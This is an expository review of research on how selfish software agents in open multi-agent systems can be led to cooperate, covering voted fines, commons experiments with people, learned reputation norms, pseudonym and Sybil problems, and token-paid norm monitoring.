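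Selfish voters were much more dangerous in the vote on τ, where they were programmed to want the lowest threshold even if it bankrupted the pool. Voters in the harvesting game forecast the full effect of a lenient rule on themselves. They also have identical interests, so their elections don't test what happens when a majority can gain at a minority's expense. Zosh and colleagues leave differences between agents to future work.

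### Why the elections stopped improving the fines

Doubling the number of elections produced no noticeable improvement. The winning party never changes its schedule, so any improvement has to come from the losing party, which can usually make only small changes to its own.

Suppose party A's schedule gives voters 0.115, and party B can reach at most 0.11 through small changes. B keeps losing, so A has no reason to look for a schedule that gives voters 0.16. Zosh and colleagues compare this to an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, since A has to offer voters only slightly more than B can.

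The votes may also give the loser too little guidance. Four voters with identical interests will often agree, in which case B gets no votes whether its schedule is slightly worse than A's or far worse. When two of B's schedules get equally few votes, B keeps the newer one, so its schedule can keep changing without getting any better.

Part of the gap between the elections and the planner could come from how much each one searched. The planner kept the best result from 25 starting points, whereas a series of elections ends with whatever its two parties have reached.

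The elections did not produce graduated sanctions, one of Ostrom's principles, either. Zosh and colleagues call a schedule graduated if the first fine is small and each further unit adds more to the fine than the last. Under the elected schedule, the fine is 2.92 for taking 3 units but only 1.75 for taking 4. The fine for taking 1 is 2.70, although an agent that takes 1 while the others take 2 already receives −0.55.

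Such oddities can persist because agents rarely pay a fine once they have learned to take 2. Changing the fine for taking 3 from 2.92 to 1 would then barely change anyone's forecast, so it would win few votes. Zosh and colleagues suspect that the final shape depends heavily on the parties' random starting points.

The planner came closer to graduated sanctions, but only when the agents generalised. A heavy fine for taking 3 would also have discouraged these agents from taking 2, so the planner kept that fine low and charged the maximum for taking 5. These fines still don't meet the definition of graduated sanctions, because they rise by 0.99, then 0.71, then 8.30.

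When the fines went back to the group instead of being lost, the planner had little reason to be lenient. It charged 0.80 for taking 3 and about 10 for taking 4 or 5. These results cover only how fines vary with the size of a violation, since the model does not include repeat offences.

The program also acts as a central enforcer of the rule the members choose. It observes every harvest without error and automatically deducts the right fine, so no agent has to monitor the others or take the risk of punishing them. The winning party always carries out its promises.

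### When people vote to protect a resource

Experiments with people show how important that automatic enforcement is. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five people a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group, or "generation". If it took more, all later generations received nothing. After each generation, there was an 80% chance of another.

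When people decided for themselves, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10. But one person who took 20 could ruin the pool even if the other four took 10 each. Only four of the 18 games that continued to a second generation had a refilled pool, and none did by the fourth generation.

In another 20 games, each person proposed an amount and everybody received the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted through every generation.

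The voting rule can by itself make a pool much more likely to survive. Suppose 68% of people want to take 10, the rest want to take 20, and groups of five form at random. If people act individually, a pool survives only when all five want 10, and the probability of that is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. Under the median rule, it survives when at least three of the five want 10, and the probability rises to about 81%.

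People also chose differently under voting, with 88% proposing 10 or less, which would raise the probability to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the vote reassured people who were willing to hold back but feared that others would not.

Voting still worked fairly well when restraint was less attractive. Reducing the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points lowered a pool's chance of survival by 4.6 points, and reducing the amount a group could safely take by 10 units lowered it by 14.6 points.

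The median rule failed when it didn't apply to everyone. In another 20 games, the vote bound three people, while the other two took as much as they wanted without knowing the result. If the three voters take 10 units each, only 20 remain for the other two, and either of them can take all 20. Hauser and colleagues used their participants' decisions to simulate 10,000 pools over 15 generations. Only 1.5% of pools survived when the vote bound three people, compared with 84% when it bound all five.

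The success of full voting also depended on people who cared about later generations. A purely selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool, because the harm fell on others. In the harvesting game, selfish voters protected the resource only because they had to live with the result. In an open system, agents that expect to stay have the same reason to vote for restraint. Agents about to leave, like Hauser and colleagues' participants, will not bear the harm themselves, and they may not share those participants' concern for whoever comes next.

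Members can also propose the rules they vote on. In *Collective Choice in the Commons*, Walker and colleagues (2000) let participants anonymously propose rules for allocating a shared resource and then vote on them. Groups used the resource substantially more efficiently under both majority voting and unanimity than without collective decisions. Participants did not communicate face to face (*Voting on Allocation Rules in a Commons Without Face-to-Face Communication*, working paper, 1995), so the improvement did not require discussion. However, the experimenters made sure that everyone obeyed the rules that passed.

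### Voting without enforcement

In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015) tested voting and enforcement separately. They divided 160 students into 40 groups of four. Each student moved a marker around a computer screen to collect tokens worth two cents apiece. New tokens appeared faster where many remained, and a group that collected them all had to wait for the next round.

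Each group played nine four-minute rounds. The first three had no rules. Before the fourth, half the groups voted on how to manage the tokens, for example by waiting 60 seconds before collecting any or by dividing the field into four private areas. The other groups had to use the rules the voting groups had chosen, so that differences in the rules would not distort the comparison.

In half of the voting groups and half of the others, members could also punish one another during rounds four to six. A member could give up one token to take two away from somebody else. Unlike the fines in the harvesting game, these penalties required a member to notice an offence and pay to punish it.

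In rounds seven to nine, nobody could punish. DeCaro and colleagues' statistical estimates, which allow for differences between the rules, imply these average harvests for those rounds:

| How the group got its rule | Punishment in rounds 4–6 | Tokens per group, rounds 7–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Voted | Yes | 280 |
| Imposed | No | 267 |
| Voted | No | 256 |
| Imposed | Yes | 207 |

Before they had any rules, the groups collected about 230 tokens on average. Groups that had voted and been able to punish did best, even after they lost the power to punish. Groups with an imposed rule and punishment did worst. Once punishment ended, these groups used up their tokens after about 125 seconds, while the other groups' tokens lasted about 210 seconds.

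The amount of punishment can't explain this difference. Members punished one another 30 times in the groups that voted and 36 times in the groups with imposed rules, or about once per group per round.

Voting without punishment was no better than having a rule imposed, mainly because members who lost the vote tended to break the rule and collect more tokens, while the winners kept to it. The option with the most votes won, and in 19 of the 20 voting groups that was only two votes out of four, so half the members had wanted something else.

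When punishment was available, the losing voters complied from the start, although they didn't yet accept the rule. They gradually accepted it and kept complying after punishment ended. DeCaro and colleagues suggest that punishment made them comply long enough to see that the rule worked.

Other experiments have found similar limits. Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, found no significant difference between groups that chose their rules and groups whose rules the experimenters imposed. DeCaro and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment by Rauchdobler and others, in which voting on a minimum contribution was no better than imposing one because the losing voters did not cooperate.

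Even when combined, voting and punishment can do harm. According to DeCaro and colleagues, a 2008 study by Björn Vollan found that the combination helped South African groups with little trust in one another but harmed Namibian groups that already trusted one another. The participants in DeCaro and colleagues' own study were strangers, so its results may apply mainly to groups with little trust.

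A selfish software agent that loses a vote has the same reason to break the rule as a student who loses one. But the students who had both voted and been able to punish kept following their rule after punishment ended, which DeCaro and colleagues attribute partly to feeling that the procedure was fair and feeling close to the group. The selfish learners in the harvesting game have no such motives, and they learned to take 5 when there were no fines, so a designer could not expect them to keep taking 2 for long after the fines stopped.

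## Agents that learn whom to call good

Even without fines, selfish agents can have a reason to behave well if their treatment of one partner affects how others treat them later. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. It depends on a shared standard of good conduct, because an agent that refuses to help a known cheat can itself look like a cheat. Carr and colleagues' program supplied that standard by specifying which votes every agent should disapprove of. Agents from different designers would have to agree on a standard themselves.

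### Sixteen ways to judge an act

The usual model is a form of the prisoner's dilemma. When two agents meet, each either helps the other or refuses. If an agent helps, it loses c and its partner gains b. Since b is larger than c, two agents that help each other both gain, but an agent that refuses avoids losing c whatever its partner does. Each agent has a label, good or bad, which its future partners can see.

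In these models, a social norm is the rule that gives an agent a new label after each meeting. Suppose the norm considers only whether the agent helped and whether its partner was good or bad. There are then four possible situations, and the norm assigns one of two labels to each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 norms. Xu, García and Handfield (2019), in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, identify four under which agents that help only good partners can resist a direct invasion by agents that never help:

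| What the agent did | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Suppose agents A, B, C and D all start with good labels, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5. The next table shows one agent's act in each of four meetings.

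| Meeting | New label under stern judging | New label under image scoring |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses B | A becomes bad | A becomes bad |
| C refuses A | C stays good | C becomes bad |
| D helps A | D becomes bad | D stays good |
| A helps B | A becomes good | A becomes good |

A saved 1 by refusing to help B, but missed out on 5 when C, which had no part in that first meeting, refused to help A. Under stern judging, C saves 1 by punishing A and keeps its good label, so it has no reason to leave the punishment to others. D loses its good label for helping a bad agent, just as Axelrod's metanorm penalised agents that did not punish a defection. Under image scoring, C gets a bad label for refusing A, which discourages agents from punishing cheats.

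Xu and colleagues report an earlier finding that only stern judging and simple standing support cooperation when a central planner imposes one norm on everyone.

The labels have no built-in meaning, however. If a program stores them as 0 and 1, agents could treat either one as "good". Agents without instructions must therefore coordinate on how to respond to each label and on what conduct earns it.

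### When the scoring rule is given

*Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed, 2014) avoided both problems by supplying the rule. Its agents all estimate the same unknown quantity from noisy measurements, as sensors tracking one target might. In each round, an agent may be paired at random with a neighbour, and each decides whether to send the other its estimate. Sending costs c, and receiving an estimate improves accuracy by an amount worth b. An agent that can't use past behaviour to predict its neighbours never sends anything, because sending has no effect on what it expects to receive.

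The protocol gives each agent a score for each neighbour, which it updates after every meeting:

new score = r × old score + (1 − r) × act

The act counts as 1 if the neighbour shared its estimate and 0 if it didn't. A higher r makes the score change more slowly. Each agent assumes that the chance of its neighbour sharing equals the product of their scores for each other, so an agent that shares now is more likely to receive estimates later.

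After t meetings, an agent that always shares has a score 1 − rᵗ higher than it would have if it never shared. With d again as the weight given to the next round, adding up the future gains and costs shows that sharing pays when

b/c > (1 − d × r) / (d × (1 − r) × θ)

where θ is the neighbour's score. Yu and colleagues' simulation sets d at 0.99 and r at 0.95. An estimate from a neighbour with a perfect score must then be worth at least 1.2 times the cost of sending one. At a score of 0.5 it must be worth 2.4 times the cost, and at the minimum score of 0.1, 12 times. The minimum keeps scores from sinking to zero, which would end sharing between two neighbours permanently.

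The result depends on strong assumptions about how agents look ahead. Each agent decides as if it would meet the same neighbour in every future round and as if both agents' estimates and the neighbour's score would stay the same. An agent that met this neighbour only every fourth round would need a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 1.2.

Agents also misjudge how neighbours will respond to their scores. They expect a slightly lower score to make a neighbour slightly less likely to share, but the neighbour shares whenever the score is above a threshold. That threshold is about 0.4 if an agent gains three times as much from receiving an estimate as it loses by sharing one. An agent could therefore share at only every second meeting, keep a score of about 0.5, and still receive every estimate.

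Yu and colleagues tested the protocol with 20 agents and scored the network on a combination of its estimation errors and the resources it used for sending. When sending took few resources, the network did about as well as one whose agents always shared. When sending took many, it did about as well as one whose agents never shared, and better than one whose agents always did. In between, it did somewhat worse than the better of those two alternatives.

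These scores support something closer to direct than to indirect reciprocity, because agents don't share them with each other. An agent can cheat one neighbour and keep a perfect score with all the others.

### Learners that ignore the labels

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), agents had public labels and learned how to respond to them. Ten agents met in random pairs, 200 times per episode, for 10,000 episodes. Each agent had a Q-value for helping and for refusing a partner with each label. In the first experiments, a central observer assigned the labels by stern judging, with an error rate of 0.1%.

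Even under stern judging, the agents mostly learned to refuse help to everyone. When the partner gained five times what the helper gave up, the norm did hardly any better than one that labelled every agent bad. Models in which agents copy more successful ones predict as much as 70% to 75% cooperation under similar conditions. Even when the partner gained ten times what the helper gave up, cooperation reached only about 40%.

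The norm makes cooperation possible, but universal refusal is also stable. If everyone ignores labels, an agent that pays to earn a good one just loses money. The agents' behaviour is also volatile at first, so they can learn little from early experience about how others will eventually respond.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes how an act changes an agent's reputation, which changes the behaviour of many later partners, and only then affects the agent's own rewards. Ordinary learning methods struggle to trace a reward back to the act that caused it, and often end up doing the same thing with every partner. The paper's learner instead models how others respond to reputations and calculates how changing its own conduct would affect its later rewards. It earned 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark, but it joined a population that already followed a fixed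 norm.

#### Seeded agents

Anastassacos and colleagues tried to create such a population by adding "seeds", agents programmed to help only partners with good labels. With stern judging still in place and a benefit five times the cost, the learners reliably cooperated once about 20% of the population were seeds. The same share was enough in populations of different sizes.

A rough calculation gives the same figure. Suppose a learner gives up 1 unit of payoff to help a good partner, and only seeds respond to labels. Helping gives the learner a good label at its next meeting, which gains it 5 units if the next partner is a seed. Helping therefore raises its expected payoff when the chance of meeting a seed is above one in five.

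The learners copied the seeds' policy instead of helping everyone, because they would have lost their good labels if they had helped a bad partner. Carr and colleagues' pool had a similar advantage, since ten of its 15 agents favoured responsible behaviour from the start.

#### Introspection

The other aid, introspection, changes what the agents learn from. The program adds an imagined payoff to the actual one, based on what the agent would receive if it met a copy of itself:

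reward = (1 − w) × actual payoff + w × payoff against a copy

If helping takes 1 from the helper's reward and adds 5 to the recipient's, an agent that always helps would get 4 against its copy, and one that always refuses would get 0. If the other agents' behaviour stays the same, switching from always refusing to always helping changes the agent's reward by 4w − (1 − w), or 5w − 1. Helping therefore increases its reward when w is above 0.2, even if nobody notices the help.

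Under stern judging, introspection raised cooperation to at most 75%. Almost 90% of the learned policies depended on the partner's label, but some agents helped those labelled 1 and others helped those labelled 0. Seeds solve this by making one interpretation of the labels more rewarding. With introspection and only 5% seeds, cooperation reached at least 90%.

Introspection helps by making the agents less selfish. In an open system, an owner whose agent earns more by refusing has no reason to install introspection.

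#### When the agents assign the labels

Anastassacos and colleagues then removed the central observer. After each meeting, a randomly chosen agent labelled the two participants, using a rule it had learned. The agent received no reward for judging them well.

| Help given to the learners | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | Agents learned to refuse everyone |
| 50% seeds | 30% among the learners |
| 50% seeds and introspection | 80% |

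Introspection alone worked better than seeds alone, but the agents' strategies remained uncoordinated. The 80% result came from an introspection setting of 0.6. The paper's formula is inconsistent with its text on what this setting means, so the weight on the imagined payoff may have been 0.4 or 0.6.

With both aids, the agents settled on image scoring about 75% of the time. The result shows that learners can agree on a norm, but only when half the agents already follow a fixed policy and the rest receive an artificial reward for cooperating.

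### Why good norms disappear

A working norm may collapse just because agents aren't rewarded for judging others. Xu and colleagues studied agents that copy how more successful agents treat and label their partners. With two labels, there are four ways to respond to them and 16 ways to assign them, which gives 4 × 16 = 64 strategies. Each agent reports on the partner it has just met. Reporting doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, and no agent can shed its label by whitewashing.

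When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, small populations reached only 7% of the cooperation level achieved under the best imposed norm, and populations of 50 or more reached about 3%. Agents that always refused to cooperate made up more than 80% of the long-run population.

Agents that never help usually can't invade a population that follows stern judging. But an agent that helps the right partners but labels them carelessly earns almost the same as everyone else, because its labels affect mostly other agents' payoffs. In a population of 50, one such agent has about a 2% chance of eventually taking over through luck alone. Once careless labelling has spread, agents that refuse everyone can invade. Vengefulness declined in Axelrod's game for a similar reason.

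Xu and colleagues describe a reputation system as a public good. All the agents benefit from accurate labels, but none gains by supplying them.

Restricting the choice of norms restored much of the cooperation:

| Norms that agents may use | Share of the best imposed-norm cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern judging, simple standing | 85% |
| Stern judging, simple standing, shunning | 46% |
| Stern judging, simple standing, image scoring | 36% |
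| All 16 | 3–7% |

Stern judging and simple standing work well together because they differ only in how they label agents that help a bad partner. Unlike either of them, image scoring can label an agent bad for justifiably refusing to help a bad partner.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reputation probably needs additional mechanisms or limits on norms, even if reporting is free and identities are fixed. In an open system, the party that stores the records could impose such a limit by calculating the labels itself, and it would then also decide what counts as good conduct.

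Much recent work still gives agents a norm instead of having them learn one. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), a prescribed rule labels the learners good or bad. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) let agents form private opinions and exchange them with others nearby, but a fixed rule determines which acts the agents approve of, and each agent's reputation directly affects its reward. In one test, agents harvest a common pool of apples, which stop growing back wherever agents pick them all. Gossip made harvesting more peaceful and sustainable, so it can help learners protect a shared resource once they have a norm.

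### Learning opinions and conduct together

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without a given norm, seeds or an added reward. Their method, COOPER, gives each agent a private opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1. At each step, the agent:

1. combines its opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network
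2. decides whether to help its current partner, using its opinion of the partner and an estimate of its own reputation
3. revises its opinion of the partner, based on their last two meetings.

Training adjusts all three steps using the agent's own rewards. If a mistaken opinion leads the agent to help a partner that gives nothing back, the loss changes both how the agent acts and how it forms opinions. Because each agent uses its own opinions to decide whom to help, it has a reason to judge well that Anastassacos and colleagues' judges lacked.

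Agents with private opinions may disagree, though. Wu and Silva cite theoretical work showing that such disagreement can undermine cooperation, and that no cooperative norm is stable if agents' opinions are statistically independent. Gossip can bring opinions closer. Cooperation fell when Song and colleagues removed the gossip step, and never developed when they removed the step in which agents learn from meetings.

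#### Results

In most tests, ten agents met in random pairs. Helping lowered an agent's payoff by 0.3 and raised its partner's by 0.5, a much less favourable ratio than the five to one in the earlier studies. Song and colleagues compared COOPER with PPO, a standard learning method, and with LR2, which multiplies an agent's payoff by a factor that rises with the agent's reputation. COOPER produced more cooperation than either. It also did better than two methods designed to influence how other agents learn.

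The tested version of LR2 has the awkward side effect of making unreturned help more discouraging for agents with better reputations. An agent that helps and gets nothing back loses 0.3, and LR2 counts the full loss if the agent's reputation is perfect but only half of it if its reputation is neutral.

Song and colleagues left introspection out of the tests in which all agents learn together because, they said, it needs a predefined labelling rule. Anastassacos and colleagues had used introspection without such a rule in their last experiment, so the tests lack the most relevant comparison.

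COOPER's cooperation rate also varied greatly with the conditions. These results come from scale-free networks, with their few hubs:

| Agents | Opinions at the start | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All neutral (0) | 72.6% |
| 10 | All bad (−1) | 56% |
| 10 | Random | 48% |
| 10 | All good (1) | 38% |
| 30 | All neutral (0) | 39.8% |
| 60 | All neutral (0) | 33.6% |

Song and colleagues suggest that larger groups cooperate less because gossip has further to travel. An opinion needs about 1.6 steps to pass between two agents in a network of 10, and about 3 in a network of 60. The larger groups also had the same number of training steps as the small one, so they might cooperate more with longer training.

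A single COOPER agent did well among agents with fixed rules. In one test, the others helped only partners with a reputation above 0.5 and, without the COOPER agent, would have refused one another indefinitely. The COOPER agent helped them until its own reputation was high enough for them to help it in return. When it occupied a hub in the network, its good opinions of the others spread, and they began to help one another too.

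#### Hubs, leaves and turn-taking

When all the agents learned together, those with many connections (hubs) behaved differently from those at the edge of the network with few (leaves). A hub tended to refuse partners it had helped last time and help those it had refused. A leaf helped only some of the time if both agents had helped at their last meeting, and always helped otherwise. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to information, since hubs hear gossip from many sources while leaves depend more on their own experience and a few neighbours.

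In fully connected networks, every agent learned roughly the same pattern as the hubs. Song and colleagues simplify this pattern to two rules. An agent helps partners it rates above −0.3 and refuses those it rates below −0.6. After helping a partner, it lowers its opinion of that partner by 1, and after refusing one, it raises its opinion by 1.

Two agents that start with neutral opinions therefore help each other at one meeting, refuse at the next, and keep alternating. Each earns 0.2 over two meetings, half of what it would earn if both always helped.

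Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is stable because an agent can't gain by departing from it. But they check only an agent that refuses once and then returns to the pattern. The same two rules give a different answer for an agent that never helps:

| Agent's conduct | First meeting | Second meeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pattern | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Refuses once, then follows the pattern | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
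| Always refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent that always refuses earns two and a half times as much, and can keep refusing indefinitely. Its partner changes its opinion only in response to the partner's own acts, so it never holds the refusals against the other agent. The trained agents also receive information about what their partners did, and may respond to persistent refusal in ways the simplified rules leave out, but the argument for stability relies on those rules.

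COOPER overcomes part of the earlier failure, since its agents learn to cooperate from their own payoffs without seeds or a prescribed norm. It avoids the problem Xu and colleagues identified because every agent uses the same learning method and no agent joins with a different way of judging. The social network is also fixed, and agents normally report their opinions truthfully. An agent learns to form useful opinions from its rewards, but those rewards give it no reason to share its opinions honestly. When Song and colleagues let agents manipulate the opinions they shared, cooperation among ten agents fell from 72.6% to 47%.

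## Paying agents to monitor, and the problem of cheap identities

A bad reputation deters an agent only if the agent has to keep its name. If it can return under a new one after k rounds, its expected loss from an offence shrinks to:

p × L × (d + d² + … + dᵏ)

At the earlier values of p = 0.5, L = 2 and d = 0.9, an agent with a permanent name expects to lose 9 by offending. An agent that can change its name after one round expects to lose only 0.9, so an offence that gains 1 becomes worthwhile again.

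Carr and colleagues' pool has this weakness too. An agent that kept returning under new names would get the benefit of the doubt every time, as agent 13 did once.

### What it costs to distrust newcomers

Members could deter offenders from returning under new names by treating all newcomers badly, but honest newcomers would suffer too. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated the resulting loss. In their model, players meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating takes 1 from a player's payoff and adds 2 to its partner's. After each round, some players leave and the same number arrive. Everyone can see what each name has done, but a player can freely change its name and then looks like a new arrival.

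If names were permanent, players could trust newcomers and punish anyone who cheated by defecting against them in the next round. When players can change names freely, a cheater can avoid that punishment by returning under a new name. The players could instead agree to end all cooperation for good after a single defection. That would deter everyone from cheating deliberately, but in a large population somebody defects by mistake in almost every round, so cooperation would soon end.

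Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players, who defect against them with probability q. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round. A newcomer meets an established player 90% of the time and then loses 2q on average, so its expected payoff in the first round is 1 − 1.8q. An established player meets a newcomer 10% of the time and then gains an extra q on average, so its expected payoff per round is 1 + 0.1q.

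An established player that cheats gains 1 immediately. It has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round, and if it is, it returns as a newcomer and gets 1.9q less. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once 0.9 × 1.9q reaches 1, at a q of about 0.585.

At that level, a newcomer's first-round payoff is about −0.05 instead of 1. Established players average 1.06, and the whole population averages 0.95. If 20% leave after each round, the population average drops to 0.89, so distrust lowers payoffs most in the most open systems.

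Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which established players defect against newcomers. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Established players must always be better off than newcomers, or cheats will change their names. Defecting against newcomers creates that gap with the least total loss, because the established player gains part of what the newcomer loses.

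Friedman and Resnick report that real traders face such dues. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and people without a reputation who trade playing cards online have to send their card first.

An entry fee could replace the dues. If the fees go back to the members, people who stay briefly may not recover what they paid. If the fees go elsewhere, a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep poor but honest people out.

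Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community. The intermediary checks each person's identity, but a cryptographic method called a blind signature hides which pseudonym the person received. Members could still use ordinary names, but others would refuse to cooperate with anyone who did. This restores nearly full cooperation without exposing anyone's identity, though it still requires someone to verify who people are.

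### One owner with many names

An owner can also run many names at once, which Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named a Sybil attack. It is especially harmful where each name has a vote. Suppose 10 responsible agents run Carr and colleagues' pool and a selfish owner joins with 11 names. The owner's 11 votes decide the run-off, setting τ to 0. Each name then receives more than it contributes, so the owner gains from the attack until the pool runs out.

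An owner may be able to exploit the allocation with fewer names by using each to rank the others first. This gives the owner the same advantage as a voting bloc, without having to persuade anyone to collude.

False names also distort reputations. If ten members rate an offender at 0.1, and the offender adds ten names that rate it at 1, its average rating rises to 0.55. An owner could also cheat under one name and keep a good reputation under the others.

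Douceur asked whether members could detect one owner using several names without a trusted authority. They could set a puzzle for each name that takes a lot of computing power, such as finding an input for which a hash function returns a number ending in a long run of zeros. But the weakest honest member must be able to solve the puzzle in time, so an owner with 50 times that member's computing power can support 50 names. The members must also test all names at the same time, or the owner can solve the puzzles one after another.

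Vouching doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, in which one owner poses as many members. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an owner with three accepted names can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority on identity, except under conditions that large systems cannot realistically meet. That authority may be hard to notice. For example, a system that identifies members by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses.

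According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted party is the most commonly cited solution, but in practice someone has to check manually or in person that nobody gets more than one identity. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each attendee can get one online persona. For software agents, such a check would limit each owner's votes, however many agents that owner runs.

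### Free-riding on Gnutella

File-sharing networks were open systems with real users and no central enforcer. On Gnutella, people downloaded files from one another's computers, even if they shared none themselves. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) sampled the network's messages for 24 hours. They found that almost 70% of users shared no files and that the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses. They argued that free-riding degraded the network's performance and made it more vulnerable.

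*Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) reported a further decline in performance. Other measurements from about that time found significantly less free riding than before, so it isn't clear that the problem kept growing.

One response was to make users earn their downloads. MojoNation tried to run file sharing as an economy, according to Declan's note on the Politech mailing list about Adar and Huberman's findings. In 2006, Friedman, Halpern and Kash analysed file sharing with scrip, an internal currency that users earn by serving others and spend on being served. Users who take a new name have no scrip, so they have to serve others before they can download anything.

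### Earning tokens by checking others

In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) used scrip to pay for monitoring. Fines could also pay for it, but an agent that owes a fine can leave and rejoin under another name, so in their system agents pay before they use the service.

The example is a website where agents post content, with a norm against material such as copyrighted images. In each round, a randomly chosen agent wants to post, which is worth 1 unit of utility to it. It pays one token and asks for volunteers to check the post. A randomly chosen volunteer checks it and loses α units of utility, where α is between 0 and 1. The volunteer earns a reward only if it finds a violation, in which case the site discards the post.

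If 20% of posts break the norm by accident, a reward of five tokens gives the volunteer an average of one token per check, which is the price of a post. In general, if a fraction b of posts is bad, the reward is 1/b tokens.

Tokens have no value in themselves, but an agent needs one to post, so each agent volunteers to monitor whenever it has fewer than k tokens. If α is 0.1, a check reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1 and earns it one token on average. The token lets the agent make one post, which is worth 0.8 on average because the site discards one post in five. A volunteer has to produce evidence of a violation to collect the reward, so it can't skip the work.

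The number of tokens has to stay stable. If agents have too many, nobody volunteers to monitor, and if they have too few, many can't post. The poster's token therefore goes to another agent at random, and a random agent with at least five tokens pays the reward for finding a bad post. Alechina and colleagues explain in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) why the poster doesn't pay the reward. All agents are equally likely to make a bad post by accident, so each pays the same on average either way, and an agent needs only one token to post instead of six.

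#### The equilibrium

Alechina and colleagues proved that if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, then for some value of k no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by breaking the rule. Volunteers then check every post, and no violation gets through. This increases total welfare if each violation would do enough harm, which means more than 1.5 when b = 0.2 and α = 0.1.

But in a second equilibrium, nobody volunteers and every agent posts unchecked. Alechina and colleagues reply that the site can announce the better equilibrium and ask agents to follow it, or threaten to shut down if nobody monitors.

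They also simulated 1,000 agents with an average of two tokens each, k = 5 and b = 0.2. Even from an extreme starting distribution, the tokens came close to the predicted distribution within about five rounds per agent, and simulations that started near it stayed there for a million rounds. With 100 agents, the deviations were about ten times larger, but possibly still tolerable. Because the simulated agents followed the volunteering rule automatically, these runs test whether the currency remains stable. The argument that selfish agents would choose to monitor depends on the proof.

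For perfect monitoring, Alechina and colleagues also require the norm to apply to single actions that somebody can check in advance and prevent, such as posts, bids for jobs or bookings. They assume that a check always reveals any violation. Members of a common pool could use the scheme to check a request for water before a valve opens, but not to stop an agent that takes water without asking.

When these conditions hold, the scheme needs no reputations, so an agent has no bad record to shed. Newcomers start without tokens, so an agent cannot spend a free allowance, leave and return for another. They can earn tokens by monitoring, or receive one by chance when somebody else posts. This resembles the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, except that newcomers contribute useful work.

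### When agents break the norm on purpose

When agents break the norm by accident, monitors have violations to find. Suppose instead that agents choose whether to break it, and that a bad post is worth 2 to its author and an acceptable one is worth 1. Alechina and colleagues proved that monitors then cannot catch every violation in equilibrium. If they did, no agent would attempt a violation, so monitors would earn nothing and stop checking. Agents could then break the norm safely.

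The solution is to leave some posts unchecked, and to decide which only after they are submitted. If volunteers check half the posts, a bad post is worth 2 to its author half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1. An acceptable post is also worth 1, so agents have no reason to prefer either.

The designer then sets a small target for the share of bad posts and adjusts the checks to keep to it:

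chance of a check = 1 − target / (2 × recorded share of bad posts)

With a target of 1%, this gives:

| Recorded share of bad posts | Chance of a check | Average value of a bad post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2% | 75% | 0.5 |

Agents break the norm more often when a bad post is worth more than 1 and less often when it is worth less, which moves the share back towards the target. The designer can set the target as low as they like, but not at zero. A lower target makes rewards rarer and larger. At 1%, a monitor earns 100 tokens about once every 100 checks, and some other agent must have 100 tokens to pay it.

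### When a violation is a matter of judgement

On Wikipedia, a monitor often can't prove that an article is unbalanced, because reasonable people disagree. A monitor could also reject an article just because it dislikes the content. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces the single monitor with a randomly chosen committee, which accepts a submission if more than half its members approve.

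The committee is paid by peer prediction, a method that rewards a report according to how it compares with other people's reports. Nobody has to know the true answer, because people who judge honestly tend to agree.

Suppose 10% of submissions are bad. A monitor that disagrees with the committee pays the submitter one token. If the monitor and the committee both find the submission acceptable, the monitor gets nothing. If they both find it unacceptable, the submitter pays the monitor about nine tokens. The next table assumes that the rest of the committee judges correctly.

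| Monitor's conduct | Tokens if the submission is good | Tokens if it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "acceptable" without reading | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Always says "unacceptable" without reading | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Reads it and reports honestly, but is wrong 10% of the time | −0.1 | 8 | 0.71 |

The exact reward is slightly below nine, so a monitor that always says "unacceptable" loses a little on average. Only monitors that read the submissions can expect to earn tokens.

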